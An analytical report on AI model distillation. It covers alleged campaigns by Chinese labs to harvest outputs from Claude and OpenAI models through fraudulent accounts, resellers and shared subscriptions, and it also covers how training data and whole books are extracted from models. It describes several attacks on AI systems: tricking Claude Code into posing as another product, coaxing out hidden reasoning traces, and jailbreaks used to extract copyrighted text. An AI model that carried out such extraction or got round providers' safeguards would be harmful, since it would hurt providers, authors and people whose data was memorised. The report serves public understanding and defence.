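Anthropic then reported far larger figures on 23 February. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total, and described each company's campaign separately.

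| Company | Exchanges | What it collected | Stated basis for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, tasks that use software tools | Request data matching senior staff's public profiles |
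| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, timing against its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, the company in OpenAI's memo, accounted for less than 1%. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, but Anthropic does not say what period its count covers.

Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If so, Alibaba collected more exchanges than MiniMax's 13 million.

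On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory: the three from Anthropic's report plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). They also listed the American models each company had used. For example, they say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, and Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. They also say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into acting as a MiniMax product.

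The agencies' total of billions of tokens may be no larger than Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges, which would contain 16 billion tokens if the average exchange has 1,000. The two totals probably overlap heavily, so adding them would be a mistake.

Three weeks later, Anthropic published its own assessment of Zhipu's latest model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). It found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument in February that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. But it is weak evidence of harvesting, because a developer that never used Claude could also neglect safeguards. The specific claim about Z.AI's use of GPT-5.5 comes from the agencies.

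The most recent case is much smaller. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI says the operators did not break into a database or directly access users' stored conversations. The activity began in early July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

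Each user sent an average of four prompts over two days, fewer than many ordinary customers send. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was related.

### Resellers, account networks and shared subscriptions

The accused companies mostly could not open accounts under their own names, because Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Anthropic and the agencies, the companies used proxy resellers instead. The provider sees the reseller's account and network address and may learn nothing about the customer.

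The agencies say people in the Chinese grey market call these services "transfer stations". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they charge a fraction of the official price. Many of their customers may be programmers who want a cheap coding assistant, which helps a harvester because its requests are mixed in with theirs.

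A large reseller needs many accounts, partly because providers keep closing them. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that resell Claude. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Anthropic says people most often set up such accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups.

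The agencies also describe aggregators, which offer several providers' models through one connection and automatically hide details about the user. When a company spreads its requests over an aggregator, two cloud platforms and a reseller, each sees only some of them. If one route closes, the company's software can move the traffic to another.

Sharing a subscription exploits its flat monthly fee. If ten developers share a $200 subscription, each pays $20, and together they may use far more than the provider expected from one customer. SecureWorld reports that the agencies single out StepFun for pooling employees' accounts and spreading sessions across them.

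### Chat pages or APIs?

None of these accusers says how much of the harvesting went through chat pages. Anthropic and the agencies mainly describe harvesting through APIs and cloud platforms. OpenAI's memo refers to collecting outputs "in programmatic ways", which could mean through an API or with a program that operates a chat page. Google's figure is a number of requests, and OpenAI's figures for July are numbers of prompts and users, so the route can't be determined from either.

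MiniMax mainly wanted examples of coding and tool use, in which a model carries out a task by calling other software, such as a program that runs tests. An API customer can define those tools and record every call, but a chat page mostly offers the provider's own tools and shows only part of what they do. Most of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would therefore be awkward to collect from a chat page.

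Shared subscriptions are the most likely exception, because a premium subscription usually covers the chat site and apps. But it may also cover a coding tool such as Claude Code, which runs on the developer's computer and is neither a chat page nor a metered API. The agencies say teams of developers shared the subscriptions, so they are at least as likely to have used coding tools as chat pages.

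The scale of the harvest does not rule out collection from chat pages, because many accounts could share the work. One collector reading 10,000 answers a day would need nearly four and a half years to reach 16 million. Providers would replace their models several times in that period, and a harvester wants the newest one. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours when Anthropic released a new model. Split among 24,000 accounts, however, the same total is about 11 exchanges per account per day for two months, which a subscriber could manage by hand.

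Chat pages could have carried the traffic, but a harvester would have had little reason to use them. It would have had to keep thousands of browser sessions working and strip the layout from every answer, while resellers offered clean text through an API at a discount. Most of the documented volume therefore probably came through APIs and cloud platforms, and scraping in the strict sense may have contributed very little.

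However, Anthropic's classifiers may cover only API traffic, so a campaign on chat pages could be missing from this evidence because nobody checked for one.

Conversations that labs buy from resellers are also hard to count, because the provider does not see the sale. If a reseller sells the same million conversations to three labs, the provider's logs still show only a million exchanges. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers buying from resellers more elusive than direct collection, which may be fairly easy to stop.

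### How strong is the attribution?

Anthropic says it identified all three companies with "high confidence". It compared network addresses and examined the data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed its findings. Network addresses are weak evidence here, because traffic sent through a reseller shows the reseller's address. The link to specific DeepSeek researchers is much stronger evidence, if it is accurate. Planted false names seem unlikely to explain matches across a large campaign.

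Outsiders can't check the match. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone", but its report contains counts and conclusions, with no logs or samples of request data. It may have good reasons for leaving these out, such as protecting privacy or not teaching harvesters what to hide. OpenAI disclosed even less in September. Johnson found no technical evidence in OpenAI's statement for the link to Moonshot, and OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

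Some of the published clues have other explanations. MiniMax's quick move to a new Claude model is consistent with harvesting outputs from the best model available, but many ordinary customers also switch as soon as a better model appears. Anthropic says it also matched the timing of the traffic to MiniMax's public product plans. This is stronger evidence, though it would be more persuasive if Anthropic had published the dates.

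The counts are uncertain too. The network with 20,000 accounts mixed harvesting with unrelated customers' requests, so somebody had to separate the two, and mistakes could make the total too high or too low. Not every exchange from a lab's employees becomes training data, either. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and check its own software, and developers also test competitors' models to compare them with their own. Both uses may break the provider's rules without copying the model.

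The three agencies' advisory provides less independent confirmation than it appears to, because it repeats Anthropic's account of MiniMax switching within 24 hours and of DeepSeek asking models to narrate the reasoning behind finished answers. SecureWorld notes that the agencies also cite industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The agencies may have their own intelligence, particularly on the companies missing from Anthropic's February report, but readers can't tell which claims rest on it.

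They claim only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence that the government directed or coordinated the campaigns.

The agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's stated costs needs more support. They call its figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek got by distillation. Anthropic's count suggests that Claude's answers would have been cheap. At 5,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges come to 750 million tokens, which would have cost about $11,000 at the $15 per million output tokens Anthropic charged for its Sonnet models in 2025. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other providers, but it would need hundreds of times as much to change the $5.6 million figure substantially. The agencies might instead mean what American companies spent developing the copied abilities,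 which is a different kind of cost.

### Models released after R1

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1, by the agencies' own account, in early 2025, before most of the twelve models existed.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Available before R1 (20 January 2025)? |
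|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match any OpenAI model's name. If the agencies mean GPT-4.1 mini and nano, OpenAI released those in April 2025, also after R1.

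If "R1" and "V3" include later updates, some of the listed models could have helped with them, because DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, R1 in May and V3 again in August. But the updates don't explain the whole list, since Grok 4 came out after the May update to R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, well outside a period ending in mid-2025. Either the list, the period or the names of DeepSeek's models must be wrong.

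Eight of the twelve models could not have contributed to the R1 that surprised investors in January 2025, so the advisory is poor evidence for how DeepSeek made it. The mistake does not show that DeepSeek is innocent, because GPT-4o was available months before both original releases and the agencies may have merged records from several campaigns.

Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use the model. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers and trained on the answers without an OpenAI account. The agencies therefore seem to have listed every American model they connected with a company's training, without separating forbidden harvesting from permitted use.

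### Replies and motives

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo, The News reports. None of the three companies in Anthropic's report had responded publicly when TechInformed covered it, and none of the six in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Their silence is poor evidence of guilt, since lawyers might advise it whether or not the accusations are true.

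DeepSeek's earlier denial covered only V3's main training data, so it does not rule out deliberate distillation at a later stage of training. Mahmood says in written testimony to the House committee on China that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve R1. But "external data" is too broad a term to show by itself that the data came from a forbidden source.

The Chinese government has replied more forcefully. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory's allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reports. On 9 September, the Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Calling distillation common and neutral does not answer the accusation, which is about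 false accounts, forbidden access and the copying of competitors' models.

Critics also question the timing of the accusations. The anonymous blog insufferable.dev (2026), in *The AI Race Just Got Awkward*, argues that Anthropic benefits from repeated accusations because they help build support for legal restrictions on Chinese models. Anthropic's February report does argue that distillation strengthens the case for limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy the company already supported. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's memo likewise combined its complaint about DeepSeek with a warning about China's rapid construction of power plants.

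The government's timing is harder to interpret. A White House memo on Chinese distillation appeared in April, about a month before President Trump's planned trip to Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo could have been meant to gain leverage before the talks. But Axios also reports that Trump was expected to seek a reset of parts of the relationship, and accusing China of theft would be an awkward way to begin.

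Other critics see hypocrisy, because Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it downloaded pirated books to train its own models (Fortune, 2026). The settlement is relevant to whether the company deserves sympathy, but not to whether MiniMax collected 13 million exchanges.

The argument from timing is strongest against the 2026 statements and weakest against the original suspicion of DeepSeek. OpenAI began raising its concerns privately soon after R1 appeared, about a year before it sent the memo, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI's delay in disclosing the July campaign also has an innocent explanation. The operators had used a flaw that OpenAI needed to fix and that also affected other companies' models, so an earlier announcement could have encouraged others to exploit it.

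## What can a rival model learn from answers alone?

A student model can learn from plain text, so its developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or an API's labelled data.

The developer starts by choosing prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as 50,000 programming questions. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out bad ones, for example programs that don't run. It then trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time, given the prompt and the part of the answer that came before. At every step the student assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss is a number that shows how little probability it gave to the tokens the teacher actually wrote:

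loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over all the tokens in the answer. A token adds nothing if the student gave it a probability of 1, and adds more the lower its probability. Training changes the student's weights in small steps to reduce the loss. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) write a harvester's objective as the average of such a loss over all the exchanges it has collected, however many accounts it used.

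Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the teacher's answer has two tokens, "Canberra" and a full stop. Before training, the student gives them probabilities of 25% and 80%. Afterwards it gives them 80% and 95%, and the loss (with natural logarithms) falls:

- before: −ln 0.25 − ln 0.80 = 1.39 + 0.22 = 1.61
- after: −ln 0.80 − ln 0.95 = 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27

A student model trained on thousands of varied answers can learn patterns that also help with questions it wasn't trained on, whereas training on one example only makes it memorise a fact.

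Distillation originally trained a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to possible answers, not just on text. According to Quanta Magazine, it began with a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two other Google researchers, who wanted to compress a group of models into one. Training at the time treated all wrong answers as equally bad, and they saw that the teacher's probabilities could correct this. If a teacher gives "Sydney" 3% and "banana" almost nothing, a student trained on those numbers learns that Sydney is the more sensible mistake. Chat pages don't show these numbers, and APIs that return them usually cover only a few of the most likely tokens. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, therefore describes today's practice as training on synthetic data and says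 the original technique is impossible through commercial APIs.

### Other jobs for a teacher

A harvester can also use a teacher to grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A simple program can check a sum, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that it takes a capable model to judge whether converting a whole codebase to another programming language broke anything.

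Grades are short enough to collect from a chat page, but reinforcement learning needs a great many of them. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models this way during training. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says such grading is messy and too expensive at that scale. On this view, DeepSeek more likely used its 150,000 exchanges with Claude, some of which asked for grades, for a small experiment or to help start its own grader.

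A teacher model can also write training tasks. Anthropic says some harvesters want tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. For example, a teacher could write a faulty program along with tests that a repaired version must pass. The student learns from its own attempts at the repair, and the teacher's solution never enters the training data. CNAS describes another use, data cleaning, in which the teacher picks out duplicates and errors in text the developer already has.

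The most sought-after output is the reasoning trace, because it shows a student model both the answer and how to reach it. If the provider hides the trace, a harvester can give the model a finished answer and ask for the reasoning behind it, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. That reasoning may differ from what the model used, but it can still be a sound worked solution.

### From copied classifiers to imitation chatbots

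Early model extraction could be almost exact. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied simple models that customers had built on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services. Logistic regression, one common type, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a probability. The services returned that probability to many decimal places, so each query gave the researchers an equation. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknown numbers, which can be solved for with 101 suitable queries. A language model has billions of weights and returns text, so an imitator can't solve for the weights this way and can only aim for similar behaviour.

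In March 2023, a Stanford group trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated for less than $500. The group's own raters preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and the OpenAI model's in 89. Vicuna, trained on the ShareGPT conversations, followed that month. Its developers reported that GPT-4 rated its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's.

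Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) why such ratings mislead. Human raters judged about 70% of the answers from the team's imitation models to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and ability, these models scored barely higher than the models they started from, except on tasks that the copied data covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. Adding more copied conversations helped little, while starting from a larger model helped a lot.

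This remains the best evidence against the idea that a harvester can copy an entire chatbot by collecting enough conversations. It is less relevant to a harvester who wants one skill, and it predates models that write long reasoning traces.

### What small collections transfer

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter open model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The trained model solved 15 of 30 competition mathematics problems, up from 8 before training. The starting model already contained a lot of mathematical knowledge, and training on the traces seems to have made it work for longer before answering.

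A student model trained this way learns much more from full traces than from final answers alone. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares the two on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 57.7% after training on full traces and 5.2% after training on final answers. On MATH, which has harder problems, the scores were 15.4% and 6.8%.

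Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, ran a similar test with commercial teachers. Their untrained student scored 0.76% on GSM8K. Training on questions and answers raised that to 3.43%, and adding the reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised it to 52–55%. The near-zero starting score suggests that the untrained student failed to produce answers in the expected form, so part of the increase may reflect learning how to set out a solution. The MATH results support that reading, because the student trained on questions and answers already reached 11.25% there, and adding a teacher's reasoning raised its score by one to five points.

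A larger collection of answers can bring a student model close to its teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on 800,000 samples from R1, roughly 4 billion tokens by the estimate in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on competition mathematics, against R1's 79.8%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI says in a note that these students were trained on R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text, which makes the result more relevant to scraping.

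For coding agents, the equivalent of a trace is a transcript of the commands a model ran and what the computer returned. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an earlier project, SWE-Gym, used fewer than 500 successful transcripts to raise a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 14 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), 1,800 transcripts chosen for the quality of their individual steps produced gains of up to 10.8 points.

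A weaker agent is sometimes better to copy than the strongest one. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected 8,100 successful transcripts from each of four models on the same tasks and trained identical student models on each set. They tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model completes tasks by typing commands.

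| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Score of its 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 20.6% |

Claude usually finished in about four turns, while DeepSeek took seven, partly because it inspected files before changing them and checked the results afterwards. Yang and colleagues think the student learns from these visible checks. When they left the relevant checks out of training, the DeepSeek-trained student's score fell to 17.2%, compared with 19.1% when they left out the same number of turns at random. A student trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts also did slightly better than one trained on Claude's 8,100 successes.

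Several of the researchers work for Huawei, a Chinese company that might welcome a finding that American models make poor teachers. The benchmark also has only 89 tasks, so the gap between the best and worst students is four or five tasks. But an American-led project, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It ran more than 100 experiments and found that the top-scoring model doesn't necessarily make the best teacher. The choice of tasks made a larger difference, up to 30 points on a bug-fixing test.

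Raoof and colleagues used GLM-4.7, whose weights are public, as their main teacher instead of a closed American model. Training on their final set of 100,000 examples raised the average score of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, from 22.8% to 44.8% across seven tests. On Terminal-Bench, the trained model scored 26.2%, far below Claude Opus 4.6's 69.4%.

### How important is it to the companies that do it?

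The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim, calling distillation the core of the six accused companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They say it significantly shortens development and cuts costs. They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as their reason, but Gudibande and colleagues found that a large collection of outputs can have a small effect.

At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's figures would come to 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert agrees that this could meaningfully improve a model, since the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, had about 20 billion. But Lambert argues that volume is a crude measure of impact, because answers from a good teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, and finding out which ones help is a research problem. The experiments with coding agents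 support this argument.

CNAS uses Lambert's token estimate to argue the opposite. It says even a third of the total would exceed DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". Epoch AI put that data at 6.4 billion tokens, and a third of the total is 50 to 133 billion, or about 8 to 21 times as much. The companies' shares were also very unequal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data, while MiniMax would have collected at least 130 billion.

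CNAS also argues that well-funded companies in a competitive market would not keep harvesting if it weren't worthwhile. The cost of the data weakens that argument. Suppose a company collected 16 million exchanges today, each with 8,000 input tokens (instructions, files and earlier messages) and 2,000 output tokens. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

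| | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 128 billion | $1.02 million |
| Output | 32 billion | $1.28 million |
| Total | 160 billion | $2.30 million |

If every token were an output token, the bill would be $6.4 million, or $16 million at Lambert's upper figure of 25,000 tokens per exchange. Resellers' discounts would reduce either figure. CNAS says a training run large enough to measure the effect of distillation would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company spending that much might reasonably pay a few million more for data it expected to help only slightly.

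CNAS's remaining evidence is suggestive. CNAS quotes a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation. It also notes that China has a less developed industry for buying training data from human experts, so its companies may depend on American models instead. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says that Chinese companies prefer models because they are much cheaper and less trouble than people, and that these companies could hire their own experts if they lost access to the models. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so the writer knows the method and has an interest in defending it.

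The Zyphra researcher mainly argues that developers use copied answers early in training, to give a model some initial ability, and that the large gains come later, when the model learns by reinforcement from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed that the early step is optional by training a version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, although its base model had already picked up ChatGPT answers from the web. Lambert likewise thinks that distillation is most useful when a company enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and that its share of the final result is shrinking.

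Lambert also disputes the agencies' claim that Claude Fable 5 helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3, and thinks Fable 5 came too late to have any effect. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a company approach the best models' broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is thin. For example, Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. Savings on a single skill can be much larger. Nobody has a better figure because, as CNAS explains, a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model.

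A several-fold saving would matter a great deal to a company short of chips. The company would still have to do most of the work itself, though, so "core" seems too strong for what the public evidence supports.

A distilled model can match or outperform its teacher. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 said that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. At Anthropic, a Claude Sonnet model once outperformed the larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus.

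### Do students lose the teacher's safeguards?

Anthropic's warning about lost safeguards is plausible because a student model learns from the answers it is trained on, and someone collecting code from another model will collect few refusals to help with weapons. They also have good reason to delete any refusals they do collect, since those contain no useful work.

Copying can even damage safeguards the student already has. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), student models already trained to refuse harmful requests became more willing to comply with them after distillation on harmless tasks. The experiments used general instructions and updated only a small set of added weights, so they don't show how much damage training on code or mathematics would do.

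Distillation can improve some other traits and worsen others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models produced stereotypes more often on harmless prompts (10.5% against 4.9%) and produced slightly more toxic text. But they protected private data better. In one test, they leaked it in 5.1% of cases, against 22.4% for the instruction-tuned models.

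Student models may also learn to refuse without learning when they should. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tended to comply or refuse depending on the first sentence of its reasoning, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b decided more gradually. The paper suggests that distillation may be a cause, because the student imitates deliberation it didn't develop through its own trial and error. This is a guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

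A developer that wants a safe student can include refusals and the reasoning behind them in the data it collects. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that this works better with some teachers than others, and that a larger or more capable teacher doesn't reliably produce a safer student.

Safety traits might also pass to a student model by accident. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on a 2025 discovery that a student can acquire a teacher's hidden traits from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. But the 2025 researchers did not see the effect when teacher and student started from different base models. A rival company normally starts from its own base model, so its student is unlikely to inherit Claude's caution (or any hidden fault) this way.

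Some safeguards operate outside the teacher model. Anthropic runs separate checks on requests to Claude Fable 5.2 and sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model. A rival can't copy those checks by collecting answers, so it has to build its own. As long as the checks work, they also keep Fable's best answers on the most dangerous subjects out of the rival's collection.

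## Can a model's training data be recovered from its answers?

Some training data can be recovered, because language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes reproduce them word for word. Researchers have used this to recover people's contact details from ChatGPT and nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude.

Someone scraping a model to recover its training data needs the exact words of an existing text, while someone copying its capabilities can use any good answer, even a new one. Recovering training data often harms an author, or a private person whose email address was on a web page, rather than the model's provider.

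### How a model memorises a passage

Memorisation comes from the same training as the rest of a model's learning. The probability of generating a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the example about Australia's capital, the trained student would write "Canberra" and the full stop with a probability of 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. A longer passage needs much higher probabilities for each token:

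| Probability of each token | Probability of 50 tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| 99% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | Less than one in a quadrillion |

Repetition in the training data can produce such high probabilities. If a press release appears on a thousand websites, a model may train on the same sentences a thousand times. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, calls duplication the strongest factor. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) lists two other factors from earlier research: larger models memorise more, and a model is more likely to continue a passage correctly if the prompt contains more of it.

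The average amount a model memorises is a poor guide to how much it has memorised of any particular work. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured memorisation of 200 books in models whose weights anyone can download. The amount memorised varied enormously by book and by model, and in extreme cases a model had memorised an entire book.

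### How researchers recognise training text

Memorised training data is contained in a model's weights, and extraction means getting the model to output it. Extraction is verbatim if the output matches the original exactly. The usual test, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and check whether it generates the other 50.

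Fifty tokens is about 37 words. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose that length in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* by looking for overlaps between existing training datasets and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found no match longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that number to be safe.

Shorter matches can be coincidences. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, an open model, on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar passages that were not in that data. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the others, so about a quarter of the matches on training passages were false positives.

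The prompt can also supply the text that the model appears to have memorised. Earlier researchers had searched for prompts that made a model produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and took success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2, then used the same procedure to produce a remark from the 2026 basketball finals, which took place years after the model's training had ended.

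### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they assembled nine terabytes of text from four public datasets of the kind developers use for training. They prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model at the time, through the API and searched the public text for any 50-token stretch of its output. When the prompts were random fragments of text, only 0.02% of the output tokens were part of a match.

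They then found an unusual kind of prompt that made the model drop its conversational style and generate text resembling ordinary web pages. This made it output memorised text about 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others contained code, poems or parts of research papers. Memorised personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they checked for it.

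Nasr and colleagues used the number of repeated passages to estimate how much more text they could have recovered. A sample with few repeats probably leaves many passages unseen, and over 93% of theirs had appeared only once. Using a standard statistical method, they estimated a total of at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. They thought this was far too low, because the method had needed about 500 million examples to give a stable estimate for an open model, GPT-Neo 6B. Assuming that ChatGPT's memorised text would follow a similar curve, they estimated hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte. This figure is a guess based on one other model, and nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

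Nasr and colleagues, several of whom worked for OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, discovered the flaw in July 2023. They told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. They thanked OpenAI in their paper for helping to mitigate the flaw. The prompt did not work on any other production model they tried.

Blocking one kind of prompt leaves the memorised text in the weights. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave the chat model the beginning of each. It correctly completed the next 50 tokens in 3.5% of cases, while a less conversational OpenAI model from the same family did so in 75%. An auditor who tested only the chat model in the usual way would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

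### Whole books from commercial models

The most striking results for commercial models come from *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to recover 13 books from four models, most of which were books that an open model was known to have memorised. They gave each model a sentence or two from a book's opening and asked it to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, well above the usual minimum. As a control, they tried a novel published after the models' training, and all four failed to continue it.

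The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards.

| Model | Share recovered | Longest passage | Cost | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | 5,179 |

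Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most attempts to extract books still under copyright recovered 10% or less of the text, and attempts on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, failed with all four models.

The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and mostly reported their best run. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but they recovered more of its memorised text when they started again at each later chapter. Claude cost the most partly because Anthropic's charges add up in long conversations.

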